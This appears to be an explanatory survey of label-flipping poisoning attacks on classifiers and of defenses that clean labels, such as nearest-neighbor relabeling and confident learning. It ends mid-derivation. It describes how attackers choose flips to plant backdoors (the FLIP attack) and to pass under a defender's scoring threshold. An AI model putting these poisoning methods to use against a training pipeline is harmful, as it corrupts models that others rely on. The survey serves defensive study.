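# Cleaning and relabeling training labels as a defense against label-flipping attacks

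## Label flipping and the defenses that clean labels

In supervised classification, a model learns to sort inputs into classes from labeled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as an email or a photograph, with a training label, such as "spam" or "cat". During training, the model predicts a class for each example and computes a loss, a number that grows with the disagreement between prediction and label. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. If the label is "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. It doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so a wrong label also affects the parameters, often more than a correct one because its loss tends to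 be larger.

A label-flipping attack exploits that gap by changing the labels of chosen training examples and leaving their inputs untouched. The flip budget is the share of training labels the attacker can change. Labels are often easier to access than any other part of the system. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of collaborative spam filtering, where users' feedback becomes training data and anyone with an account can mislabel their own messages. Inspecting the emails or photographs alone reveals nothing, because only their pairing with the labels is wrong.

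The defenses against this go by the name of label sanitization: finding suspect training labels and removing, correcting or down-weighting them.

### The attacker's problem

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, write the attack as one optimization wrapped around another. Take *m* training examples with two possible classes, and let *u* be a list of *m* zeros and ones in which a one means "flip this label". With a limit of *p* flips, the attacker wants

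$$\max_{u \in \{0,1\}^m,\; \sum_i u_i \le p} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(w(u);\, x_j, y_j\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w(u) = \arg\min_{w} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(w;\, x_i, y_i^{u}\big).$$

The right-hand part describes the developer's ordinary training run, which finds the parameters *w* with the lowest average loss ℓ on the training labels $y_i^u$, including the flipped ones. The left-hand part describes the attacker's choice of flips, which maximizes the resulting model's loss on *n* separate, correctly labeled examples. The flip budget is *p*/*m*. With more than two classes, the attacker must also choose each flipped label's new class.

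Attackers solve this only approximately, because an exact answer would require retraining the model for every possible set of flips. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 examples by checking every combination. There were more than 7 × 10³⁰, and they stopped the program after a month. Practical attacks take shortcuts, such as adding one flip at a time or treating each flip as a fraction between 0 and 1 and rounding at the end. The damage they cause is therefore a lower bound on what the best flips could do, and a defense that withstands one of these attacks may still fail against a better set of flips.

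### Accidents, random flips and chosen flips

Most wrong labels are accidental rather than malicious. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, trace them to human error, ambiguous data and automated labeling systems. Much of the work on cleaning labels began with this accidental noise, often in a simplified form called class-conditional noise, where the chance of an error depends only on the example's true class. Under that assumption, a blurry cat is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. This simplifies the mathematics but is not true of human annotators.

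Experimenters flip labels at random to imitate noise, and attackers do it when they have little information. An attacker who has the training data but knows nothing about the training procedure cannot run the nested optimization above, according to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), so random flipping is one of the few options left.

Optimizing which labels to flip does far more harm than flipping the same number at random. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared four ways of choosing 20 labels to flip among 100 training points. They trained a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Uniformly random flips hardly changed the error rate. Flipping the points nearest the boundary, as a careless labeler might, did the least damage, and flipping the furthest points did more. Their optimized attack raised the error of a support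 vector machine with a curved boundary from 3.2% to 32.4% on one artificial pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another.

They then measured how many flips it took to reduce the classifier to chance accuracy on ten real data sets. On one of these, called *letter*, with 200 training examples and a curved boundary, it took flipping 31.0% of the labels at random but only 10.9% with the optimized attack. With a straight boundary, the optimized attack had less of an advantage, and the cruder furthest-first rule sometimes needed fewer flips. These are tiny two-class problems, so the exact percentages probably say little about a large neural network. The more useful result is that a variant of the classifier built to tolerate label noise withstood random flips but still did badly under optimized ones, so success against random flips is weak evidence that a defense will work against an attacker who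 chooses which labels to flip.

### Three aims

The formula describes an attacker who wants to make the model worse at everything. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning and notes that label flipping may need to affect a large share of the training set to succeed. Such an attack is also hard to hide, since a large drop in accuracy shows up in the measurements developers already make.

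A second attacker wants errors on only one group, such as loan applicants from one district or one family of malware. The outer average in the formula then runs over only that group. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski and colleagues (2020) draw examples from the chosen group, give them all the same wrong label, and add them to the training set. They choose the label that produces the highest loss. Adding examples is a slightly stronger power than changing labels already in the training set. If the group is small, the attack barely changes overall accuracy.

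The third aim is a backdoor. The model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern laid over a photograph, in which case it predicts the class the attacker chose. Backdoor attacks usually put the trigger into some training images and relabel them. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that changing the labels alone is enough. Their attack, FLIP, selects flips on clean images so that training follows much the same path as it would on a conventionally backdoored data set. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Flipping 3% of the labels made the model classify 99.7% of truck pictures containing the trigger as "deer" and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by about three points.

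### Remove, relabel or down-weight

Almost every defense first gives each training example a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. How to handle the flagged examples is a separate decision.

The simplest defense is to remove examples flagged as mislabeled. This discards the input along with the label, but it can be worthwhile even when the detector makes mistakes. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), removing flagged examples and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so the gain depended on which examples were removed.

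Relabeling replaces a suspect label with the one the defense takes to be correct. This keeps the input in use, but a wrong replacement does more harm than deletion because it leaves a false label in the training set. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) measured the accuracy of automatically generated replacements on CIFAR-100N, a set of photographs with real annotators' mistakes. Across 20,100 wrongly labeled images, the replacement was right for 31% and repeated the wrong label for 52%. Replacement labels are most useful where the detector has already found the error, but among the 9,993 of these images that looked most suspicious, they were still right for only 60% and repeated the wrong label for 5%.

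Down-weighting keeps the example in the training set but multiplies its loss by a number between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 is equivalent to removing the example, while a weight such as 0.3 keeps some of its influence in case the label is correct. Another option is to discard the suspect label and keep the input as unlabeled data, which some training methods can still use.

The scores themselves draw on four kinds of evidence:

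- **Neighbors.** The defense compares an example's label with the labels of the most similar examples. Similarity depends on the feature space, the numerical representation of the inputs in which the defense measures distance.
- **A model's predictions.** Confident learning flags a label when a model, normally one that did not train on that example, puts its confidence elsewhere.
- **Effect on the model.** Influence functions estimate how the trained model would change if one example counted for a little more or less.
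- **Loss during training.** Small-loss selection trains only on the examples that the current model fits best, on the assumption that their labels are correct. Co-teaching does this with two networks that choose examples for each other.

All four assume that a wrong label will clash with some pattern in the rest of the data. An attacker who controls part of the data also has some control over that pattern.

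### What an adaptive attacker knows

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and chooses flips to get past it. The inner training run in the formula above uses the flipped labels directly, but for an adaptive attacker it uses the labels after the defender has cleaned them, so any flip that the defense would catch is wasted.

Security researchers usually classify attackers as white-box (full knowledge of the system), black-box (little or none) or gray-box (something between). These terms can mislead when applied to label cleaning, where it helps to specify what the attacker knows about the defense. For example, Paudice and colleagues give their attacker perfect knowledge of the learning algorithm, the loss, the training data and the features, but the attacker isn't adaptive, because it selects its flips as if no defense existed.

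An attacker may know only that some cleaning takes place, which gives it reason to avoid the most obvious flips, those deep inside the wrong class. If it also knows the score, it can rank candidate flips by how suspicious they would look and weigh damage against the risk of detection. If it knows the settings too (the number of neighbors, the threshold, the feature space), it can work out in advance whether a given flip would pass. Dey and Islam model this third level. Their attacker runs the defender's own scoring code and picks the *N* flips most valuable to the backdoor, provided each scores at or below the defender's threshold. They present its success as a lower bound because it chooses only which examples to flip and does not reconsider which labels to give them.

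The last item is the trusted set, a small set of examples whose labels the defender knows to be correct. Some defenses use one to tune their settings. An attacker who can read the trusted set can simulate this tuning in advance, and one who can alter it can influence the settings it produces. Paudice and colleagues assume that the attacker can do neither, and argue that a developer can usually check a small sample by hand before deployment. Dey and Islam assume that the defender has no trusted set. Results from papers that differ on this point are hard to compare, even when their defenses look similar.

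### Hard examples

A 32-pixel-wide photograph of a small dog with pointed ears, curled up on a cushion, can be correctly labeled "dog" and still produce the same measurements as a photograph of a cat whose label an attacker has flipped to "dog". In both cases, most of the similar images in the training set show cats, a model trained on the other images predicts "cat", and the loss on "dog" stays high through much of training.

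The first photograph is a hard example, meaning a correctly labeled example that looks mislabeled because it is rare, ambiguous or near a class boundary. Hard examples are more common in some classes than in others. Dey and Islam trained a network on clean labels, then tested it on images containing a trigger it had not seen in training. It misclassified 6.1% of dogs as cats and 0.1% of trucks as deer. A defender who wants to catch every flip between dogs and cats will also discard many correctly labeled dogs.

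### Measuring a defense

Recall is the share of flipped labels that the defense catches. Precision is the share of flagged labels that really were flipped. Suppose an attacker flips 1,500 of 50,000 labels, and a defense flags 2,000 examples, of which 1,200 are flips. Recall is 80%, precision is 60%, and the defense has wrongly flagged 800 correct examples. Lowering the threshold for flagging usually raises recall and lowers precision, so either number means little without the other. Pickler and colleagues avoid this problem by having every detector flag exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels, which makes recall and precision equal, so they need to report only one number.

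AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is computed without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random flipped example as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, but a defender acts only on the top few percent, where two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can flag very different examples.

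These measures evaluate the detector, not the retrained model. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, the proposed detector reached 93.7% precision on 11 noisy settings, against 84.6% for confident learning, but the retrained models had nearly the same accuracy, 90.2% and 90.3%. Confident learning removed up to 2.8 times as many examples without lowering average accuracy. A detector with a better score can also lead to a worse model. On two of the four class pairs that Dey and Islam attacked, confident learning had a higher AUROC than a rival detector, but after retraining the backdoor worked more than twice as often as it did with the rival. Cleaning does not guarantee an improvement either. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) reports unstable results after retraining in several CIFAR-10 settings where Cleanlab, a software package for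 confident learning, was used to clean the data.

Retraining takes a full training run for each defense and each attack, which is one reason so many papers report only the detection score. The retrained model also has to be tested with the right measure. Overall accuracy suits attacks meant to cause general damage. It can stay high even when one group's error rate has doubled, so attacks on a group call for accuracy within that group. A working backdoor may lower overall accuracy by only three points, as FLIP did, so backdoor attacks call for the trigger's success rate.

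## Relabeling by nearest neighbors

Comparing a label with the labels of similar examples is one of the oldest ways to find mistakes in a training set, and it predates any concern with attackers. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, wanted to improve the nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. The classifier copies that label even when it is wrong, so one bad label causes errors on every new input that falls closest to it. Wilson's solution was to edit the training set first:

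1. For each example, find its *K* nearest neighbors among the other examples.
2. Find the commonest label among those neighbors, breaking ties at random.
3. After checking every example, delete those whose own label differs from their neighbors' commonest label.

Wilson worked out the effect for a very large training set, where an example's neighbors lie at practically the same point as the example itself. Suppose that a share *p* of the examples around that point belong to class 1, and that *K* is 3. Class 1 then wins the vote with probability

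$$q = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

Editing keeps a class 1 example with probability *q* and a class 2 example with probability 1 − *q*, so class 1's share of the remaining examples is

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}.$$

If *p* is 0.8, then *q* is 0.896, and class 1's share rises from 80% to 97%. The same arithmetic applies when every example near the point truly belongs to class 1 and an attacker has flipped a random fifth of their labels. Editing then deletes about 90% of the flipped examples and about 10% of the correctly labeled ones.

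Wilson calculated that with three neighbors, the edited classifier's error rate at any point is at most 1.149 times the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. With 20 neighbors the limit falls only to 1.066, so Wilson saw little reason to use more than three. These results assume that each neighbor's label is drawn independently. Accidental errors may come close to meeting this assumption, but an attacker can choose flips that depend heavily on one another.

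### From deleting to relabeling

Paudice and colleagues turned the idea into a defense against label flipping. They reasoned that the most damaging flips tend to lie far from the class boundary, where most of the surrounding labels are correct and a flipped one stands out. Instead of deleting a suspect example, their rule relabels it, and the cleaned data can then train any kind of model. The rule has two settings, the number of neighbors *k* and a confidence threshold η (eta) between 0.5 and 1:

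1. Set one example aside and find the *k* closest of the others, using ordinary straight-line distance between their features.
2. Find the commonest label among those neighbors and the share of them that carry it.
3. If that share is at least η, give the example that label.
4. Otherwise, leave its label alone.

The defender does this for every example and can repeat the whole pass until no label changes.

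The main experiment set η to 0.5. When there are only two classes, one label always holds at least half the votes, so the condition in step 3 is always true. The rule therefore replaces every label in the training set with the majority label among the example's neighbors, regardless of the example's own label. The final model learns from the predictions of a nearest-neighbor classifier, rather than from a training set in which only suspicious labels were changed.

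They tested the rule on three two-class data sets: breast cancer measurements, handwritten 1s and 7s, and emails that were spam or not. They randomly split each data set ten times into 100 examples for training a linear classifier, 100 for a trusted set used to choose *k*, and the rest for testing. At each step, their greedy attack tried flipping each remaining label in turn, retrained the classifier each time, and kept the flip that did the most harm. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples this way takes 1,810 training runs.

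Without the defense, flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the classifier's error by 2.8 on the breast cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the emails. With relabeling, the error was close to its level with clean labels on the breast cancer data and the emails, and very slightly higher on the digits. Relabeling also raised the error slightly when there was no attack, probably because it overwrote some correct labels.

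This attacker did not know about the defense, so it chose flips that would hurt an undefended model, and the relabeling then undid them. The trusted set was also as large as the training set, so the developer could have trained on the trusted examples alone.

### What the two settings do

Paudice and colleagues varied *k* and the threshold η on the breast cancer data. With η at 0.5, a larger *k* defended better against many flips, while a smaller *k* gave slightly lower error when there were few or no flips. The results depended more on η than on *k*. With *k* at 10, a higher η made the defense less effective because the rule changed fewer labels, and a lower η slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

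A simple calculation shows why η matters so much. Take an example deep inside one class, where all the true labels are the same, and suppose that an attacker has flipped 20% of the labels at random. The number of flipped labels among its ten neighbors follows a binomial distribution, which gives these results:

| η | Votes needed out of 10 | Flipped labels corrected | Correct labels overwritten |
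|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 96.7% | 0.64% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 87.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 67.8% | 0.008% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 37.6% | under 0.001% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10.7% | under 0.001% |

Inside a class, a low threshold corrects nearly all random flips and overwrites very few correct labels. Most of the correct labels it overwrites are near the class boundary, where an example may have many neighbors that really belong to the other class. Paudice and colleagues accepted this because they expected the rule to overwrite a similar fraction of correct labels in both classes, so that the errors would have little effect on the final classifier.

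### Flips that fill a region

The binomial calculation holds only if the flips are scattered. With *k* = 10 and 200 random flips among 1,000 training examples, an example has six or more flipped neighbors about 0.6% of the time if most examples lie well inside their own class. Relabeling then reduces the number of wrong labels from 200 to about six, plus some of the 26 or so examples whose neighbors split five to five.

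Now suppose that the attacker finds a region containing 250 examples of one class and puts all 200 flips there. Four-fifths of the labels in the region are now wrong, and about 97% of its examples have six or more flipped neighbors. The rule keeps about 193 of the 200 flips and "corrects" about 48 of the 50 labels that were right. The training set had 200 wrong labels before cleaning and has about 242 afterward. (The real figure would be a little lower, because examples at the edge of the region have some neighbors outside it.)

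Raising η to 0.8 hardly helps, because the rule would still overwrite about 34 of the 50 correct labels and correct almost none of the flips. A filter that uses only the data cannot distinguish a flipped majority from a correct one.

A larger *k* can help because it brings in neighbors from outside the region. If the surrounding examples are correctly labeled and share the flipped examples' true class, they form the majority once *k* is more than about twice the number of flips, or 400 here. But a vote among 400 neighbors also overwrites any correctly labeled group of fewer than about 200 examples that lies among examples of another class. The vote can't distinguish a rare group from a flipped one, so hard examples can lose their correct labels too.

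Paudice and colleagues left attacks of this kind to future work, both flips that work together and flips chosen to be hard to detect. Later tests suggest that even an attacker who ignores the defense can defeat it. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, used the relabeling rule as a comparison for their own defense, which trains a support vector machine while repeatedly flipping its most influential labels. One of their data sets was 50,000 film reviews, with each review represented by 768 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. They flipped the reviews that had the most influence on a fine-tuned version of that model, then measured the accuracy of a support vector machine with and without relabeling:

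| Labels flipped | No defense | With relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 90.1% |
| 25% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 87.9% | 83.2% |
| 35% | 86.6% | 76.7% |
| 40% | 85.8% | 70.6% |

The defense made things worse at every level of attack, and by 15 points at the highest. Random flips would be unlikely to cause this, because a vote among ten neighbors would reduce the number of wrong labels even if 40% had been flipped at random. The most likely explanation is that influential reviews lie close together, so flipping them produced regions where most labels were wrong. Bal and colleagues had an interest in their own method winning, but they did tune the rule's threshold for each level of flipping. Their own defense reached 86.4% at the highest level, only slightly better than no defense.

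They also used an artificial data set of 2,000 points in two crescents and flipped points far from a straight boundary between the classes. Paudice and colleagues expected such flips to stand out. But final accuracy was the same with and without relabeling, at 82.3% with 15% of labels flipped and 77.1% with 20% flipped. An attack that starts with the furthest points probably flips most of the points at the far ends of the crescents, so a flipped point's neighbors there are mostly flipped too. With no attack, relabeling reduced accuracy from 96.8% to 88.1%.

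### The best possible attack on a neighbor vote

A greedy attack shows only that some damage is possible. In *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues (2023) looked for flips that are provably close to the worst possible. Their attacker may flip at most *m* labels and tries to maximize the number of points that get the wrong label from a vote of their *k* nearest neighbors. With two classes and η = 0.5, this is in effect the number of wrong labels left after relabeling, so their result applies to the defense as well as to the k-NN classifier they studied.

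The algorithm has three steps:

1. **Divide the space.** It splits the data at random into cells, which are small where points are dense and large where they are sparse. The probability that a point ends up in a different cell from any of its *k* neighbors is at most ε, a number the attacker chooses.
2. **Search each cell.** It tries every possible set of flips within a cell and records the most harmful set of each size. This is possible in principle because the number of points in a cell has a limit that doesn't grow with the data set.
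3. **Share out the flips.** It goes through the cells one by one, working out how to divide the *m* flips among them for the greatest total damage.

The expected number of wrongly labeled points is within ε*n* of the true maximum, where *n* is the number of examples. With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, the attack would fall short of the best possible one by at most 50 points on average.

The running time is $n \cdot 2^{2^{O(d + k/\varepsilon)}}$, where *d* is the number of features. This is linear in the number of examples, but the double exponent makes the method impractical. With *k* = 10 and ε = 0.05, *k*/ε alone is 200. The result still suggests how an adaptive attacker could proceed, because it shows that the problem breaks up into small local searches. An attacker could follow the same plan with far less computation by accepting a good set of flips in each neighborhood instead of trying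 every possible set.

### Flips near the boundary

An attacker can also get past the rule in the opposite way, by flipping labels where the neighbors already disagree. Suppose an example near the class boundary has six neighbors with its own true label and four with the other. At η = 0.8, neither label has the eight votes it needs, so the rule leaves the example's label unchanged whether or not the attacker has flipped it. At η = 0.5, the rule does overwrite the label, but the attacker can reverse the majority by flipping two of the six neighbors. Deep inside a class, the attacker would have to flip six out of ten.

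The attacker usually pays for this in damage, since a wrong label beside the boundary moves it only a short way. In the small experiments by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, flipping the points nearest the boundary did less harm than any other choice. Abrishami, Dadkhah and colleagues, in *Classification and Analysis of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in IoT*, measured the difference on 20,000 records of network traffic, some benign and some from attacks on internet-connected devices. They trained support vector machines after flipping either the nearest or the furthest records:

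| Boundary | Labels flipped | Accuracy, nearest flipped | Accuracy, furthest flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0% | 98% | 98% |
| Straight | 20% | 82% | 76% |
| Straight | 30% | 76% | 66% |
| Curved | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Curved | 20% | 81% | 80% |
| Curved | 30% | 71% | 65% |

The nearest flips did less damage in all these cases, but with a curved boundary and 20% of labels flipped, the difference was only one point. Abrishami and colleagues think this is because the records lie so close together that the distinction between near and far matters little. On data like this, an attacker could avoid the conspicuous flips and still do almost as much damage.

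Bal and colleagues argue that flipping the points that define the boundary should do more damage than flipping distant ones, because support vector machines can tolerate outliers. The measurements above are evidence against this when the attacker chooses points by distance alone. The attacker in their paper instead chooses points by the weight the trained model gives them, which is a better guide to their influence.

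### Malware and network traffic

Relabeling is worth trying on security data because attackers can often reach the sources of the training examples. *Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees* (2024) applied a neighbor vote to a collection of web addresses with randomly flipped labels. When the vote differs from a label, the system changes the label and raises an alarm. A sudden rise in alarms might reveal an attack even if some of the corrections are wrong.

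Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2019), in *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems*, tested a harder case on Android apps. Their attack sorts the apps into two clusters and calculates each app's silhouette value, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much better the app fits its own cluster than the other. It then flips the labels of apps with negative values, which fit the other cluster better. The attack requires no knowledge of the model or the defense, but it tends to pick apps between the clusters, where a neighbor vote is least reliable. Malware and harmless apps can have very similar features, and Taheri and colleagues criticize the relabeling rule for failing where the classes overlap.

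They report that their own two defenses are up to 19% more accurate than the earlier state of the art. Both defenses use correctly labeled validation data, a fifth of each data set, to train models that predict new labels for the training examples, while Paudice and colleagues used their trusted set only to choose *k*. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the additional trusted labels and not from a better way of finding flips.

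Abrishami and colleagues tested relabeling with ten neighbors after flipping 30% of the labels in their traffic data at random. On average over five rounds, the method changed 384 correctly labeled attack records to "benign" and 30 correctly labeled benign records to "attack", and it missed 132 flipped labels. They concluded that the method is not a powerful defense against random flipping.

That seems harsh. If the flips covered 30% of all 20,000 records, as their description suggests, relabeling reduced the number of wrong labels by over 90%, from 6,000 to about 550. The more serious problem is that most of the remaining errors were attacks labeled "benign". By the same count, about 945 records had that label after cleaning, and more than half of them, 507, were really attacks. The rule also overwrote correct labels less evenly than Paudice and colleagues had expected. Only 477 of the records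 were benign, and about 334 of those would have escaped flipping. The rule overwrote 9% of these correct labels, compared with 3% for attack records.

### Neighbors in a learned feature space

Straight-line distance works poorly on raw photographs. Two pictures of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel if the dog has moved, and pictures of a dog and a cat on the same cushion may differ in only a few. Distance works better on features from the later layers of a trained neural network, which tend to place images of the same class close together.

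In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) compared training examples using features from the network's second-to-last layer and removed an example if its label was not the most common among its neighbors. They tested this defense against attackers who made tiny changes to correctly labeled images so that the network placed them among images of another class. They did not test it on flipped labels, but the effect is similar, since the changed image's label disagrees with those around it.

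In one test on CIFAR-10, with *k* = 5,000, the defense removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones. In another, with *k* = 50 and sets of 500 images, it removed all 510 poisoned images across 102 attacks, but also 4.3% of the clean images. Peri and colleagues recommend setting *k* to between one and two times the number of examples in the largest class. With a smaller *k*, a tight cluster of poisoned images can outvote the clean images around it. With a larger *k*, the vote includes too many examples from other classes, and the defense starts to remove clean images. Accuracy fell slightly when *k* was more than twice the class size and sharply when it was more than four times the class size.

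The defense became less reliable when the class under attack had fewer than about 70% as many examples as the others, because there weren't enough correctly labeled neighbors to win the vote. Duplicating the examples in that class until it matched the others in size restored nearly perfect protection. Duplication would be risky against label flipping, because it would also copy any flipped examples in the class.

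These results also relied on a network that had learned its features from clean data. A defender whose labels are under attack may not have one, and training a network on the flipped labels can make them hard to detect. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes this problem for a measure that multiplies the similarity of two examples' features by the similarity of the changes each example would make to the model. As training continues, the model overfits to the wrong labels, and a mislabeled example becomes more similar to the class it was wrongly given than to its true class, so its new neighbors have the same label it was wrongly given.

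One solution is to learn the features without using labels. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026) does this for a system that identifies individual radio transmitters from their signals. It first trains a network on the signals alone, then scores each example by the share of its nearest neighbors that have the same label. The paper calls this "inherently immune to confirmation bias". That description fits the features, because flipped labels can no longer affect which examples are neighbors, but the scores still depend on the neighbors' labels, which may themselves be flipped.

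*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) checks labels with a trained model as well as with nearest neighbors. Its system, Relabeler, first compares each example's label with the majority label among its neighbors and puts the examples that agree into a clean set. It then trains a model on that set and uses it to check the rest. If the model predicts an example's original label, Relabeler treats this as evidence that the label is correct, even though the neighbors disagree. It replaces any labels that remain suspect with the most probable label.

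The second check should save some hard examples that a neighbor vote alone would relabel, such as an unusual dog image surrounded by cat images. It offers less protection against flipped labels that fill a region, because they agree with their neighbors. Those examples go straight into the clean set and help train the model used to check the remaining examples.

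## Confident learning

Instead of asking an example's neighbors, a defender can train a classifier on part of the data and compare its predictions with the labels in the rest. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, made this into a general filter while working on maps of vegetation from satellite measurements:

1. Split the training set into parts (four, in their experiments).
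2. Set one part aside and train several kinds of classifier on the others.
3. Use each classifier to predict the labels in the part set aside. A prediction that differs from an example's label is a vote to remove the example.
4. Do the same for every other part, remove the examples with enough votes, and train the final model on the rest.

This way of rotating the parts is called cross-validation, and it ensures that no classifier is used to check a label it trained on. Brodley and Friedl used a decision tree, a nearest-neighbor classifier and a linear classifier. Their majority filter removes an example if at least two of the three predict a label different from the one given, and their consensus filter removes it only if all three do.

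If three classifiers each misjudge 20% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent, the majority filter removes 10.4% of the correctly labeled examples and keeps 10.4% of the mislabeled ones. The consensus filter removes only 0.8% of the correctly labeled examples but keeps 48.8% of the mislabeled ones.

Real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so the filters did worse than this in practice. In one test on the vegetation data, Brodley and Friedl changed 435 of about 3,060 labels, swapping types that people confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland. The majority filter caught 82% of the changed labels and discarded 20% of the unchanged ones. The consensus filter caught 58% and discarded 7%. A nearest-neighbor classifier was 76.5% accurate without filtering, 82.8% with the consensus filter and 85.0% with the majority filter, so in this test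 catching more wrong labels was worth losing more correct ones. The same classifier was 87.3% accurate when trained on the original labels.

The majority filter did badly on a second data set, where the task was to predict the severity of bush fires from the weather. The data set had one class for days without a fire and seven for days with one. Before Brodley and Friedl had changed any labels, the filter cut the 972 fire days in the training set to 49. They suspected that the weather measurements weren't enough to distinguish the severity classes, or that the original rankings were too subjective. A filter of this kind removes whatever its classifiers cannot predict, including hard examples.

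### From probabilities to flagged labels

Brodley and Friedl's filters use only the class that each classifier predicts. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed for data with accidental errors, also uses the predicted probabilities. Models are often more confident about some classes than others, so a probability of 0.7 may be high for one class and low for another. The method therefore sets a separate threshold for each class:

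1. Use cross-validation to get a probability of every class for every example, from a model that did not train on that example.
2. For each class *j*, average the probability of *j* over the examples labeled *j*. This average is the threshold $t_j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p_j(x),$$

where $X_j$ is the set of examples labeled *j* and $\hat p_j(x)$ is the predicted probability that *x* belongs to *j*.

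3. Build a table of counts called the confident joint, with a row for each label and a column for each likely true class. An example labeled *i* goes in row *i* and column *j* if its probability for *j* is at least $t_j$. If it reaches several thresholds, use the most probable of those classes. If it reaches none, leave it out.
4. Calibrate the table by scaling each row to add up to the number of examples with that label, then dividing everything by the size of the data set. The result estimates how common each combination of label and true class is.
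5. Remove the examples that appear to be mislabeled, and train a new model on the rest.

Here is the calculation for ten made-up photographs:

| Photograph | Label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| B | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
| C | cat | 0.85 | 0.15 | cat |
| D | cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat |
| E | cat | 0.40 | 0.60 | none |
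| F | cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| G | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| H | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | dog |
| I | dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | dog |
| J | dog | 0.70 | 0.30 | cat |

The six photographs labeled "cat" have an average cat probability of 0.667, and the four labeled "dog" have an average dog probability of 0.675. These are the two thresholds, and they give this confident joint:

| | Likely cat | Likely dog |
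|---|---|---|
| Labeled "cat" | 4 | 1 |
| Labeled "dog" | 1 | 3 |

Photograph E isn't counted because it reached neither threshold. Calibration makes up for this by scaling the first row from a total of 5 to a total of 6, which gives 4.8 and 1.2. The second row already adds up to 4, so it doesn't change. Dividing the four cells by ten gives 48%, 12%, 10% and 30%, so the method estimates that 22% of the labels (12% + 10%) are wrong.

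Confident learning flags F and J, the two photographs outside the diagonal. Suppose F is a dog whose label an attacker flipped, J is a correctly labeled dog that looks like a cat, and E is a correctly labeled cat half hidden by a blanket. Recall is then 100% and precision is 50%. Flagging every label that differs from the more probable class would also have included E, so the threshold kept one of the two hard examples from being wrongly flagged.

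Northcutt and colleagues tried five rules for choosing which examples to remove. The simplest, just mentioned, removes every example whose most probable class differs from its label. Their default removes every example outside the diagonal of the confident joint. Two others take only the number of errors from the calibrated table and choose the examples by ranking. "Prune by class" removes the estimated number of errors from each label, starting with the examples that have the lowest probability for their own label. "Prune by noise rate" removes the estimated number for each pair of classes, starting with the widest gap between the other class's probability and the label's. The fifth rule removes only the examples that both rankings select. In the table of ten photographs, every rule except the simplest removes F and J.

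The final training run gives extra weight to classes that lost examples. In the calibrated table, an estimated 42% of all examples are true dogs and 30% are true dogs with the right label, so each remaining dog gets a weight of 42/30, or 1.4.

### When the method finds every error

Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the confident joint flags every wrong label and no correct ones. The proof assumes class-conditional noise. If 15% of dogs have the label "cat", for example, every dog had the same 15% chance of getting that label.

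A model trained on these labels learns to predict the labels, errors included. An ideal model would give every dog a probability of 0.85 for "dog" and 0.15 for "cat". The first theorem assumes such a model and adds two conditions:

- For each true class, the correct label is the most common one.
- Each label is more common in its own class than in any other.

To see why this is enough, write the "dog" threshold as an average over the true classes of the examples labeled "dog":

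$$t_{\text{dog}} = \sum_i p(\text{label dog} \mid \text{true class } i)\; p(\text{true class } i \mid \text{label dog}).$$

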